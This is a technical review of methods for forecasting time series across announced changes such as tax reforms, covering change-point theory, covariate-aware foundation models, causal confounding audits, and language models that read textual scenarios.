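The change point n* is the last observation under the old relation. The weights w₁ and w₂ are the coefficients of the old and new relations that generate the data, not the transformer's own weights.

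If nobody knows n*, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error comes from Bayesian model averaging. After the change, it works as follows:

1. For each candidate change point k, drop the data up to k and fit the rest by ridge regression, which pulls the estimated weights towards zero when there is little data. This gives a forecast m_k.
2. Multiply the prior probability of k by the probability of the observed data if k were the true change point. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This gives a weight α_k.
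3. Add up α_k × m_k over all candidates.

Suppose two candidate dates for the change are equally likely before we see the data, with forecasts of 4 and 8, and the data is three times as probable under the first. Their weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the combined forecast is 5. If the date is known, it is the only candidate and has a weight of 1, so the forecast is the one for that date.

The formula could also be used when an announcement leaves the date open. After the Bundestag adopted the German act in September 2024, a forecaster could have given a high prior probability to 1 January and a low one to 1 April. Dudley and colleagues assume that all candidates are equally likely, but the method does not depend on this. For a bill that may fail, the forecaster would need to add a candidate in which nothing changes.

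Dudley and colleagues prove that a four-layer transformer can approximate this average as closely as desired. The first layer computes running totals of the data. The second subtracts the total at each candidate date from the latest total, which leaves the sum of the observations after that date. The last two layers turn these sums into forecasts and weights. In this construction, each candidate date needs its own attention head, a component that fetches information from other positions in the context, so knowing the date reduces the number of heads needed to one. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them, so the researchers also ran experiments.

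### Four levels of information

Dudley and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences of 30 pairs in which the change came anywhere from just after the 10th pair to just after the 20th. They then tested the models on 5,000 sequences in which it always came just after the 12th. They supplied the timing of the change through the positional encoding, the numbers that mark each observation's place in the sequence. The table shows the errors at each level of information.

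| Information about the date | Before the change | First forecast after it | Later forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Higher, because the model hedges | Very large | Fall over several observations |
| An interval that contains it | Higher, because the model hedges | Very large | Fall over several observations |
| Exact date, supplied one step after the change | Higher, because the model hedges | Very large | Match those of the model informed in advance |
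| Exact date, supplied in advance | Lowest | About the same as with no data | Fall as new data arrives |

The first two rows match because every training sequence changed within the same interval, so a model given no date information could still learn that interval. In practice, the experiment therefore compares three levels of information.

An exact date helps even before the change. A model given the date can rely fully on the old relation until then, whereas models without the date have to allow for the possibility that the relation has already ended. At the change, the model with the date immediately drops the old relation but has no observations of the new one. In the simplest case, where x is always 1 and the prior and noise variances are both 1, ridge regression estimates the new weight as n/(n + 1) times the average of the n new observations. The estimate is zero before any observations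 arrive, half the first observation after one, and two-thirds of the average after two.

At this point, the other models' errors rose to almost ten times those of the informed model, which is more than the theory suggests. If w₁ and w₂ are independent draws from the same distribution, using the old weights gives an expected squared error only twice as large as predicting zero, ignoring noise. The regimes in the experiment may have differed more than independent draws would.

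Real announced changes are usually smaller. If a tax cuts average sales from 100 to 80, a model that keeps forecasting 100 is off by 20, but one that discards the earlier data and starts from zero is off by 80. As in the econometric example, a replacement forecast helps only if it misses the new level by less than the size of the shift. A forecaster who supplies a date therefore needs to know what the model will use in place of the earlier data.

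In a second experiment, each observation in the 40-step sequences depended on the previous one, and the change came after step 17. The model told the date in advance again recovered fastest, and the model told afterwards caught up as soon as it received the date. So for forecasts one step ahead, having the date early rather than just after the change improves the forecasts before the change and the first one after it. The benefit lasts longer for forecasts many steps ahead.

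### When old data says something about the new regime

Discarding the old data is wasteful if the regimes are related. Dudley and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the new weights, w₂, were the negative of the old weights, w₁, plus a small random difference. The best method estimates w₁ from the old data and centres the prior for w₂ on the negative of that estimate. The prior's variance reflects both the uncertainty about w₁ and the random difference, and the method updates the prior as new data arrives. If it estimates the old weight at 3, the first forecast after the change uses −3 instead of 0.

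The transformer given advance notice performed about as well as this method. It had learned during training that the weights change sign, but training data contains no such examples for a first-time reform. A forecaster can instead use outside evidence to relate the new level to the old one. If a similar tax reduced sales by a fifth in a neighbouring country, the forecaster could centre the prior for the new level on 0.8 times the old one.

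### Disease outbreaks and policy changes in Thailand

The first real test used infectious disease data from Thailand from 1980 to 2021. Dudley and colleagues took windows of 30 time steps around known policy changes. For each window, they gave a pretrained model the start of that window and the complete data from all the others, including those for other diseases. The model belongs to the TabPFN family, which makes predictions from tables. Each row contained the position in the window, the standardised case count, a label for the expected direction of the shift (up or down) and, in two of the three versions, an encoding of the distance to the change.

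The model then forecast the next three values. The encoding reduced the average absolute error by about 25% for forecasts that began shortly before the change and extended past it. The advantage faded after the change, as the model began to receive data from the new regime.

The result is encouraging because the model needed no retraining and the other windows gave it examples of how such changes unfold. But all three versions received the direction label, so the 25% measures what the date adds for a model that already has the direction. The date alone might help much less, but the researchers did not test that. Suppose cases are equally likely to rise or fall by 20. The average forecast is then no change, whether or not the forecaster knows the date. Knowing the date would justify a wider margin of error, but the test did not score margins of error.

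The version without the encoding also had some information about the date, because the change always fell between steps 10 and 20 in the other windows and the model had access to each row's position. The comparison is therefore closer to one between an exact date and a rough one, so it may understate the value of a date.

Other features of the test may have made forecasting easier than it would be in practice. The other windows could come from later years, but a forecaster in 1995 would have only earlier policy changes to learn from. Dudley and colleagues do not explain how they assigned the direction labels. If they based the labels on the outcomes, the labels would leak information about those outcomes. They also do not say whether they standardised each series using the whole window. If they did, unusually high values before the change would have been a sign of a fall after it. They do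 not report the number of windows, so it is hard to tell how much the 25% depends on a few of them.

### Federal Reserve meetings

In the second real test, which concerns the Federal Reserve's interest rate announcements, the model predicted the next day's value of the federal funds rate (the rate at which American banks lend to each other overnight) and of the S&P 500 share index. Dudley and colleagues' abstract describes this as forecasting volatility. The model used the last ten values, the latest change, and the average and standard deviation over five days. Two of the three versions also received the number of business days to or from the nearest announcement, either as a plain number or as sine and cosine waves. Each forecast used about three years of data.

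For both series, the average error was lowest with the plain number, slightly higher with the waves, and highest without dates. Dudley and colleagues show these errors only as bars in a chart, without values, so their results support this ranking but not an estimate of the gain's size.

Knowing the meeting dates probably lowers the average error for the share index only slightly. The Federal Reserve holds eight scheduled meetings a year, and the error is averaged over about 250 trading days. If errors on the eight affected days were typical, cutting them by a quarter would lower the overall average by only 0.8%. The federal funds rate barely moves between meetings, so its errors are concentrated around them and the dates could help more. Reporting the error separately for days next to a meeting would have been more informative for both series.

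This is also easier than handling a first-time change. Three years of data contain about 24 meetings, so the model can learn what usually happens around one, much as Prophet learns the effect of a holiday. The dates come from the Federal Reserve's historical records, which include emergency meetings such as those of March 2020. If the researchers kept these, the model sometimes received a date that nobody knew in advance.

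Dudley and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only a single change point and linear relations. They suggest that this matters little in practice because both real tests involve several changes and nonlinear behaviour. This argument is only partly convincing for Thailand, because each window was centred on a single policy change.

### Learning from earlier drift

Other researchers try to predict changes from how the data has changed before. Some methods forecast what future data will look like and train a model on artificial samples of it. Others forecast the model's parameters. *FreKoo++* (2026) defines the general task, temporal domain generalization, as learning from datasets collected at successive times and performing well on a later one that was not available in training. In the more flexible form of the task, the method must produce parameters for any future date.

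This works well when change follows a regular path. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) tests a method called LoTiC on 20 datasets, each rotated by 18 degrees relative to the one before. After training on the first 15, LoTiC classified points in the last five with over 97% accuracy. On rotated images of handwritten digits, it made about half as many errors as the best competing method. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) describes a method that instead keeps several models from different periods, forecasts where the next dataset will lie relative to their datasets, and averages the models accordingly.

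Results on ordinary data are much weaker. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested simple ways of predicting future parameters on tasks such as summarising news, sorting academic papers and classifying satellite images. One method extends the latest step:

future parameters = latest + α × (latest − previous).

It did worse than using the latest model. On news summaries, the researchers chose α using future data, which no real forecaster has, and the best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative. A negative value means that moving back towards the older parameters worked better than moving forward. Averaging past models did not reliably help either. The researchers did not test more elaborate methods like LoTiC, which they considered impractical for large models, so their results do not rule those out.

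Madaan and colleagues conclude that progress depends on explicit assumptions about how the data will change. An announcement can supply such an assumption, and it can contradict the trend. For example, repeating the previous year's cut to France's corporate tax rate would have predicted the 2022 rate exactly but given 23.5% for 2023, when the law kept the rate at 25%.

Methods that adapt to incoming data get feedback late. Zhao and Shen (2024), in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, point out that a model forecasting 24 steps ahead has to wait 24 steps before it can check the whole forecast and learn from it. In their tests, errors were on average 107% higher after updating models with the latest example available in practice than after updating them with a newer one whose outcome would still have been unknown. Their method, Proceed, estimates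 how far the current input has moved from recent training examples and adjusts the model before it forecasts. It reduced the average error of several forecasting models by 21.9%, and did 10.9% better than earlier online adaptation methods. But Proceed infers the change from the current input. On the day before a tax rise, that input may show nothing unusual, or only a rush to buy, which suggests rising demand just before demand falls.

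*Black-Mamba* (2026) divides drift into a predictable part and an innovation, which past information could not have predicted. It argues that adaptation is justified only as far as a model can track the predictable part. Whether an announced change counts as predictable depends on the information the model has. A first-time tax rise is an innovation to a model given only sales figures, but a model that is also given the law can predict at least when the rise will come.

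Knowing only the date of a change is most useful when the change brings back earlier conditions, which *Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025) calls recurring concept drift. When a temporary tax cut is due to expire, for example, the forecaster can use data from before the cut to predict how people will behave after the expiry date, because the old rate will apply again. Some habits may have changed since then, but the old data is still likely to give a better first forecast than the most recent data.

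## Giving a forecasting model the planned future values

Many announcements give the size of a change's cause as well as its start date, such as a tax of 50 cents a litre or a new price or dose. A forecaster can enter these numbers as a known future covariate, a variable whose values are available for the forecast period as well as for the past. For the sugar tax, the variable would be between 10 and 20 cents in each past month and 50 cents in every month from January.

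### How models read planned values

Chronos-2, a small Amazon model with 120 million parameters, infers how a covariate affects the outcome from the history it receives in use. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, describe how it works. For the sugar tax, the steps would be:

1. The model rescales the tax and the sales separately, using the average and spread of their past values.
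2. It cuts both series into short stretches. A marker separates the future values it has (the tax) from those it lacks (the sales), which it fills with zeros.
3. One kind of attention combines information from different periods of the same series. Another, called group attention, combines the tax and the sales within the same period.
4. The model produces a range of forecasts for each future period, such as the level that sales have a 10% chance of falling below.

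Most large collections of time series contain only single, unrelated series, so Ansari and colleagues also trained the model on artificial groups in which some series affect others, at once or after a delay. On fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks, turning on group attention cut the error by a further 4.1 percentage points relative to a simple seasonal forecast. That average is weak evidence of how well the model handles announced changes, because many of the tasks have no planned values and the rest use only values that occurred in real data.

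Other models use covariates more crudely. Google's TimesFM-2.5 fits a linear regression of the outcome on the covariates in the same period, then forecasts what the regression does not explain. TabPFN-TS treats each period as a row in a table. *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (Won, 2026) tested both on simulated machines whose output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. Changing the planned input barely changed either model's forecasts.

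This limitation matters when people stock up before a tax rise, because sales in March then depend on the tax in April. A forecaster can work around it by adding columns for the tax in neighbouring months. When Won gave TimesFM-2.5 the previous 32 inputs, the model's responses rose to between 81% and 108% of the true size, although their shape was still often wrong. Won did not test columns for later periods, which a forecaster would need in order to predict stocking up before a tax rise.

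Chronos-2 does use earlier inputs, but its responses were only 33% to 80% of the true size. One cause is that it compresses extreme values with the arcsinh function after rescaling them. Suppose the sugar tax was 10 cents in half the past months and 20 cents in the other half, so the average is 15 and the standard deviation is 5. The old maximum of 20 cents is 1 standard deviation above the average, and a new tax of 50 cents is 7 above it. Compression changes these values to 0.88 and 2.64, so the new tax appears three times as far from the average as the old maximum, instead of seven times. Undoing the compression increased the response on five of six kinds of machine but improved the forecasts' accuracy on only two.

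### The error floor without planned values

Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a model that sees only the history of a series cannot get below a certain error when outside interventions affect it. They call this limit the Autoregressive Blindness Bound. In a simple case, where the outcome is a predictable part plus β times an intervention u, the expected squared error is at least

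β² × Var(u | history),

where the variance measures how uncertain u remains after one has seen the history. Take the earlier bill with a 70% chance of passing, which would lower the average from 100 to 80. The floor is 0.7 × 0.3 × 20² = 84, so even the best single forecast typically misses by about 9.

Dai and colleagues accept that this statement is trivial in itself, since nobody can account for something they do not observe. But they argue that it refutes the common hope that a large enough model could learn from past data to anticipate any future intervention. Their argument is convincing for unprecedented reforms but less convincing for interventions that follow a pattern, such as a central bank's response to inflation, because past data then reduces the uncertainty about u.

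Entering the planned value removes this floor, but the model still has to estimate β, the size of the effect.

### Values inside and outside the past range

*WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models estimate such effects from a history. It takes 100 series from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, and adds effects of exactly known size. For example, doubling the number of processor cores halves the load on each core. Each history contains 1 to 64 events, during which one to five covariates depart from their normal values. The model then receives the planned covariate values for one more event, which either repeat those of a past event (a Replay future) or lie outside the range in the history (a Novel future). Varying the histories gives 37,665 tasks.

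Skill is the percentage by which a model's error is lower than that of a forecast that repeats the last value. Across all models, skill ranged from 48% to 85% on Replay futures and from −7% to 50% on Novel ones.

| Model | Type | All tasks | Replay | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Language model | 73 | 85 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 70 | 84 | 43 |
| TimesFM-3 | Time-series foundation model | 62 | about 75 | about 42 |
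| TS-ICL | Time-series foundation model | 61 | 80 | 24 |
| XGBoost | Decision trees | 43 | 65 | 7 |
| Linear regression | Regression | 26 | 49 | −7 |

The language models led even though they received the series as plain text and are not specialised forecasters. But they were slow. Claude Opus 4.8 took about four and a half minutes per series at its highest tested reasoning effort, while t0-gamma, the best time-series foundation model overall at 65%, took 0.04 seconds. Waiting minutes per series is practical for a finance ministry forecasting the effect of one tax but not for a retailer with a million products.

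The language models' lead depended on how many covariates changed at once. With one covariate, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a skill of 75% on Novel futures. With five, they fell to 19% and 15%, behind t0-gamma at 27%. On Replay futures, the number of covariates made little difference. One likely reason for the fall is that all covariates in an event push the outcome in the same direction, which makes it hard to separate their effects. A reform package that changes a tax, a subsidy and a minimum price on the same day would cause the same difficulty.

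Skill on Novel futures rose from 24% with the fewest past events to 58% with the most for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 6% to 35% for Chronos-2. On Replay futures, a single past event was often enough. Part of the gain on Novel futures may come from how Ashok and colleagues chose the new values. For covariates that raise the outcome, they set the new value by adding between 5 and 12 to the largest past multiple of the normal value. If that multiple was 2, the new value is 3.5 to 7 times the old maximum, but if it was 8, the new value is only 1.6 to 2.5 times the old maximum. A longer history is more likely to contain a multiple as high as 8, which makes the new value a smaller jump. The sugar tax, at 2.5 times its old maximum, would be at the upper end of this easier range.

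### Policies absent from the history

Each covariate in WhatIf-Bench has changed at least once before. Pan, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *CovNovBench*, also cover policies that have never been in force in the history of the series. They compare familiar conditions with three kinds of novelty, which they illustrate with a shop's discounts:

- Out of support: the shop offers 40% off after never going above 20%.
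- Policy switch: it replaces its discounts with a buy-one-get-one-free offer.
- Policy onset: it offers a discount on the product for the first time.

The benchmark contains 88,476 series from four datasets. The first simulates tumours under radiotherapy and chemotherapy. The second contains measurements from German rivers, where the flow upstream helps to predict the flow downstream. The third contains the blood pressure of real intensive-care patients, and the fourth combines records of such patients with simulated treatments and outcomes. Pan and colleagues ran six foundation models on these series without further training.

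The table shows the range of the six models' average errors. An error of 1 is about the size of the typical change from one period to the next in the historical data.

| Dataset | Familiar | Out of support | Policy switch | Policy onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tumours | 0.5–1.1 | 0.7–1.3 | 1.8–2.2 | 23–31 |
| Rivers, moderate departure | 1.1–1.5 | 1.9–3.1 | – | – |
| Rivers, extreme departure | 1.1–1.5 | 5.4–9.6 | – | – |
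| Patients, real outcome | 0.5–1.1 | – | 0.7–1.2 | 0.8–1.4 |
| Patients, simulated outcome | 1.1–1.7 | – | 1.3–1.7 | 2.6–2.9 |

Pan and colleagues found that a model's error was higher than its own error under familiar conditions on the same dataset in 52 of 54 cases. The two exceptions were TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai-1.1 after policy switches in the simulated patient outcomes.

The tumour figures for policy onset overstate the problem somewhat. The error is divided by the tumour's typical change per period, which is small because an untreated tumour probably grows smoothly, and this makes the error look large. But in the periods when treatment changed, four of the six models also predicted the correct direction only 21% to 27% of the time. They had been shown only growth, and presumably predicted more of it when the treatment made the tumour shrink.

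Pan and colleagues say the models' predictions of direction were often close to chance (50%), which was true of several models and datasets but not all. After policy onset, five of the six models still predicted the direction of real patients' blood pressure correctly 68% to 77% of the time. On the river data, the models were near chance even under familiar conditions, at 41% to 53%, so novelty cannot be the cause there.

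Policy onset would be hard to forecast even with better models, because the history contains no information about the policy's effect. The same is true of an event indicator before the first event. Any response must come from what the model learned in training about other series, and a column of zeros followed by ones looks the same whether it stands for chemotherapy or a discount. Pan and colleagues suggest giving models other series in which the policy has already applied. For a first discount on one product, those could be series for similar products that were discounted earlier.

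### Observing a value and setting it

Even a long history with many price changes can mislead, because somebody chose those prices for a reason. A sales forecast for weeks when the price is low can differ from a forecast of what would happen if the shop lowered the price. *Causal Forecasting* (2021) uses the standard notation do(x = x*) for setting a variable x to the value x*. P(sales | price = 8) is the distribution of sales in weeks when the observed price is 8 euros, while P(sales | do(price = 8)) is the distribution of sales if the shop sets the price to 8 euros.

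Suppose a shop normally charges 10 euros for a product. Demand is normal in half of all weeks and weak in the other half. The shop has cut the price to 8 euros in every weak week but in no normal one, and the cut always increases sales by 20 units.

| Week | Sales at 10 euros | Sales at 8 euros | What the shop did | Sales in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal demand | 100 | 120 | Charged 10 | 100 |
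| Weak demand | 60 | 80 | Charged 8 | 80 |

The data shows sales of 100 at the high price and 80 at the low one. A model trained on it will predict that cutting the price reduces sales by 20. As long as the shop keeps its habit of cutting the price in weak weeks, this model forecasts perfectly, because a low price indicates a weak week.

Now the shop announces that it will charge 8 euros every week from January. The model forecasts average sales of 80, but the shop will sell 120 units in normal weeks and 80 in weak ones, an average of 100. If the shop had instead announced that it would never cut the price again, the model would have forecast 100, but sales would have averaged 80. The model ranks the two plans in the wrong order, and more data of the same kind would increase its confidence without correcting the error.

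A record of demand, such as the number of visitors, would not be enough to correct the error. The shop always cut the price in weak weeks and never in normal ones, so no two weeks with the same demand had different prices. If it had forgotten the discount in a few weak weeks, the data would include weak weeks with sales of 60 at 10 euros and others with sales of 80 at 8 euros, and the difference would be the true effect of the discount. Choosing the price by tossing a coin each week would reveal the effect even without a record of demand, because sales would then average 80 at the high price and 100 at the low one.

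Governments also choose policies in response to circumstances. If a government raises a tax only when consumption is growing fast, tax rises will seem to reduce consumption less than they do. Even a correct estimate from past changes is subject to the Lucas critique.

### An audit of four models

Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested whether foundation models make the shop's mistake. The audit was preregistered, meaning that Bai fixed the criteria for classifying the results before running any foundation model. The simulated data contains a control X, an outcome Y and a cause Z that can affect both, like the price, the sales and the level of demand:

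X_t = 0.5X_{t−1} + αZ_{t−1} + noise

Y_t = 0.5Y_{t−1} + X_t + γZ_{t−1} + noise

Raising X by 1 always raises Y by 1 in the same period. In "observational" histories, α is above zero, so Z influences both X and Y. In "randomised" histories, α is zero, as if X were set by chance. Bai had each model forecast Y twice, once with the planned values of X and once with slightly higher ones, and took the difference as the model's estimate of X's effect on Y. The confounding gap is the estimate after an observational history minus the estimate after a randomised one. It should be zero, because the true effect is the same in both.

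| Model | Estimated effect after a randomised history (true effect 1) | Confounding gap with Z hidden | Share of the gap left when Z's past and future are given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 58% |
| TiRex-2 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 107% |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.88 | 0.57 | 89% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.32 | 0.95 | 88% |

TabPFN-TS and TimesFM-2.5 ran on fewer combinations of α and γ, so their gaps are not directly comparable with the other two.

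When Z is hidden, no method could find the true effect from an observational history, so the gaps in the middle column do not by themselves show a weakness in the models. The gaps in the last column do, because ordinary regression closes the gap completely once it has Z. TiRex-2 failed in an unusual way when given Z's future values, relying on Z so heavily that it partly ignored X, and its estimate after a randomised history fell to 0.63. In practice, a forecaster would seldom have those values, since the shop does not know in advance which weeks will be weak. Giving Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 only Z's past values barely changed their gaps.

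The models also estimated effects that did not exist. Bai set the true effect of X to zero and either hid Z from the models or gave them only its past values. The models' average estimates were between 0.44 and 0.72 after observational histories, but correctly zero after randomised ones. Longer histories did not close the gap, as one would expect if the problem is how the data arose rather than how much of it there is.

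Forecast accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can compare plans. On DoTime, a separate set of simulated systems, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 forecast the outcome better than any other method that lacked access to the true system. But they got the direction of the intervention's effect right only 68% and 67% of the time, compared with 77% for a simple regression that did not correct for common causes.

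Bai also used data from two laboratory devices, a wind tunnel and a box of coloured lights, whose controls had been changed at random, so the true effects can be estimated reliably. The models' responses were 20% to 50% of the true effect in the main wind-tunnel test and 60% to 80% in the light test. These errors are in the opposite direction from the confounding gaps, and they match Won's finding that Chronos-2 responds too weakly. Which error is larger depends on the data, so a forecaster can't correct for both with a single multiplier.

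### Attempts at repair

Bai first tried fixes that need no training, but adding noise to the history or supplying extra series with randomised controls left most of the gap. The extra series made Chronos-2's estimates more accurate after randomised histories but did not change its estimates after observational ones.

Further training had a larger effect. Bai trained Chronos-2 for a few minutes on 3,000 artificial series with randomised controls. The gap shrank by 78% when the model had only Z's past and by 82% when it also had Z's future, but the average error on ordinary hourly series rose by 47%. When Bai mixed in artificial series like those from the model's original training and adjusted only a small set of added weights, that error rose by only 1.4%. The gap shrank by 52% and 61%, which met the preregistered target of closing at least half the gap while raising the error by no more than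 5%. Bai had tried many variants by then, so some of this success may be due to selection, although three runs of the final method gave similar results.

The less demanding repair mostly removes the errors that Chronos-2 made beyond those of ordinary regression. When X had no effect and the model had only Z's past, its estimate of the effect after an observational history fell only from 0.47 to 0.41, which is about what a regression without Z gives. A shop that used the repaired model on its old price data would still get a misleading answer. On the laboratory devices, the repaired model still responded too weakly in the wind tunnel, and it now responded too strongly in the light test.

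Won's repair had similar limits. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 for 26 minutes on simulated machines raised its responses to between 83% and 96% of the true size, but standard engineering methods fitted to the same history were still clearly better on most of the real machines. The model also lost some of its ability to forecast single series.

### Using planned values for an untried policy

Before relying on a forecast of an announced change, a forecaster can run the model twice, once with the old value of the policy and once with the new one. The difference between the two forecasts is the model's estimate of the change's effect. If it is close to zero, the model has in practice produced the neutral forecast. If it is large but the policy never varied in the history, the data don't support it, and the forecaster should replace it with an outside estimate.

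Sometimes the forecaster can restate a new policy in terms of something that has varied before. There is no past data on a first sugar tax, but there is on the price of sugary drinks. If the forecaster enters the expected price including the tax, the model can treat the tax as a price change, though the new price may be outside the past range. For the British banking law, the corresponding variable was the interest rate on deposits. The method assumes that people respond to a tax as they would to any other price rise of the same size, and that the forecaster can predict how much of the tax sellers will pass on to buyers.

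The past prices may still have followed demand, as in the shop. A retailer with enough time before the effective date can vary prices at random across its shops and measure how demand responds. This test would probably overstate the effect of a tax, because customers can avoid one shop's higher price by going elsewhere but can't easily avoid a tax that applies everywhere. A government usually can't run such a test, so experience from elsewhere matters more.

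The simulated results carry over only partly to real policies, because WhatIf-Bench is easier than reality in several ways. Its past events are not responses to the outcome, so the shop's problem does not arise. The added effects are smooth, contain no noise and always move the outcome in one direction. Ashok and colleagues chose this design partly because the original simulators were hard to use. In the data-centre simulator, interventions often pushed the system into a new regime that nobody could have forecast from the history. The benchmark leaves out those cases, although they are the closest to a regime change in the strict sense. A skill of 50% on Novel futures therefore probably overstates how well a model would forecast the effects of a reform that causes such a change.

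The real data in CovNovBench suggests the same conclusion but is hard to interpret. When a patient gets worse, doctors start drugs that raise blood pressure, and very high flows upstream often come with heavy rain downstream, so forecasts may be less accurate at such times whether or not the covariate is new. Pan and colleagues also ran each model once and did not estimate how much the results would vary.

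WhatIf-Bench is harder than real use in one respect. Ashok and colleagues replaced the variable names with meaningless labels, so a language model could not tell that a column contained a speed limit or a number of processors. A user forecasting the effect of a sugar tax would have no reason to hide the names.

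## Describing the coming change in words

A covariate gives the size and date of a planned change but not its meaning, so a numerical model has no basis for predicting that a country's first sugar tax will reduce sales. A language model has learned about many taxes from text, so it may be able to predict the effect from a sentence such as "from January, a tax of 50 cents a litre applies to sugary drinks". It then estimates P(future | history, text) instead of P(future | history). This is hard because the text usually describes only the cause, and the model must infer the size, timing and duration of the effect.

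### Turning a sentence into numbers

Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024), in *Context is Key*, created the benchmark on which much of this research builds. Their simplest method, Direct Prompt, needs no training:

1. The prompt contains the past values with their dates, the text, and the dates to forecast.
2. The language model writes a value for each future date. Each token depends on everything before it, so a sentence about the future can change the numbers.
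3. Software repeats the request 25 times, and the spread of the answers serves as the range of uncertainty.

The benchmark has 71 tasks, mostly built on real series such as electricity use, road traffic and cash withdrawals. In each task, the text gives information that is missing from the history. In one, customers will be unable to reach a cash machine during a stated period, so withdrawals will be zero. The score compares the whole range of forecasts with the outcome. If the text concerns only part of the forecast period, that part gets half the weight, however short it is. The score also penalizes forecasts that break a stated limit.

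The best model, Llama-3.1-405B, had an average error of 0.159, 67% lower than its error without the text. Chronos-Large, a numerical model that cannot read text, had an error of 0.326. The gap was wider on the tasks with information about the future, where Llama's error was 0.075 and Chronos's was 0.379.

These tasks are easier than forecasting the effect of a law. The text was always right, because Williams and colleagues altered the data to match it where the real data did not contain the event. In the cash-machine task, the text also determines the answer. Models still sometimes failed badly. GPT-4o had the best average rank, but a few forecasts that missed by at least five times the range of the true values raised its average error to 0.274. One of these failures followed a text with scientific notation. An operator could catch errors of this size with a simple check against past values.

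A language model can also work with a numerical forecaster. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the numerical model generates possible paths and language models search among them for one that fits the text. Neither kind of model needs retraining. Other systems learn from data how text relates to numbers. *TimeHF 2.0* (2026), for example, describes a retail system that reads business plans and learns from sales how demand responds to them. This approach suits recurring events such as promotions, but not a tax introduced for the first time.

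### Correct explanations without better forecasts

A poor forecast may mean that the model misunderstood the text, or that it understood the text but did not apply it. To tell these apart, Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, had models explain how the text would affect the forecast before making it. The researchers wrote a correct explanation for each *Context is Key* task and had five people check it. Three language models then judged whether each model's explanation contained the same points. A forecast counted as improved if including the text at least halved the error in the part of the forecast period that the text concerned.

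Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, explaining the effect correctly and improving the forecast in 75% of tasks. The smallest models mostly failed to explain the effect. Larger ones usually explained it correctly but did not always produce a better forecast. Ashok and colleagues call this failure the Execution Gap, and it persisted in the strongest models they tested.

The size of the gap is uncertain because a forecast that was already good without the text has little room to improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro had fewer full successes than the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B, but its average error with the text was less than half as large (0.108 against 0.247). Still, a model that gives a sensible explanation may not give a sensible number. As with planned values, an operator can check for this by comparing forecasts made with and without the announcement.

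Explaining the effect is also harder outside this benchmark. In *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a search agent collected news and stated why each event would affect a particular series, such as a share price. Human specialists agreed with only 17.3% of the stated reasons. Many of the reasons linked broad economic news to a single product or company without support.

Ashok and colleagues also tested three ways to improve forecasts or reduce their cost. In the first, the language model receives a numerical model's forecast and changes only what the text affects. This gave the lowest error for 13 of 17 language models, but the comparison favours it because it uses the best of six versions of the method for each model and only one version of Direct Prompt. For GPT-5.2, four of the six versions beat Direct Prompt, and the best cut the error from 0.271 to 0.167. Only one version beat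 it for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only slightly (0.110 against 0.114), while none did for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The second method adds one solved example of the same kind to the prompt. This cut GPT-4o's error by 48%, but it cut the error of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 4% to 7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's error did not fall. For Japan's 2014 tax rise, the example could have been the 1997 rise. For a first-time change, the example would have to come from another country, and the researchers did not test examples that differ so much from the task.

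The third method saves money by sending only the hardest tasks to a large model. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the small model, sending a fifth of the tasks to Llama-3.1-405B cut the average error from 0.592 to 0.316 when the best of seven models chose the tasks, but only to 0.581 when the worst did.

### Changing only the scenario

A model can reduce its error without responding sensibly to the text. For example, a model that lowered its forecast after any announcement would do well whenever the outcome happened to fall. *What If TSF* (Jang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by keeping the history fixed and changing only the scenario.

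Their benchmark has 114 starting points, 38 for each of three subjects: the price of natural gas in the United States, the value of the dollar, and a political party's support in polls. The model receives 24 past values and a general description of what influences the series, and forecasts the next 20 values. It first makes a neutral forecast, then a separate one for each scenario. At each step h,

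revision_h = forecast with the scenario_h − neutral forecast_h.

R is the average revision over the 20 steps, and η is a small tolerance set for each subject. The benchmark applies four tests:

- Direction: R has the expected sign and is larger than η in size.
- Contrast: R is higher for a scenario that should raise the series than for one that should lower it, by more than η.
- Intensity: a stronger version of the same condition moves the forecast further in the expected direction, by more than η.
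- Restraint: an irrelevant scenario leaves the forecast almost unchanged.

Two experts in each subject checked that the scenarios justify the expected results. Jang and colleagues also gave the models true scenarios, which describe conditions that occurred during the forecast period, and measured how often these reduced the error. The table gives percentages.

| Model | True scenario reduced error | Direction | Contrast | Intensity | Restraint |
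|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 55.6 | 71.8 | 68.1 | 54.3 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.8 | 80.9 | 77.6 | 65.2 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.5 | 87.8 | 84.6 | 73.9 | 85.1 |
| DoubleCast | 66.1 | 89.4 | 82.1 | 67.8 | 66.5 |
| MoiraiAgent | 67.3 | 90.1 | 83.9 | 76.5 | 71.8 |

DoubleCast adds a text reader to a numerical model. MoiraiAgent, from Salesforce, lets a language model (here GPT-4o) call a numerical forecaster (here Chronos-2).

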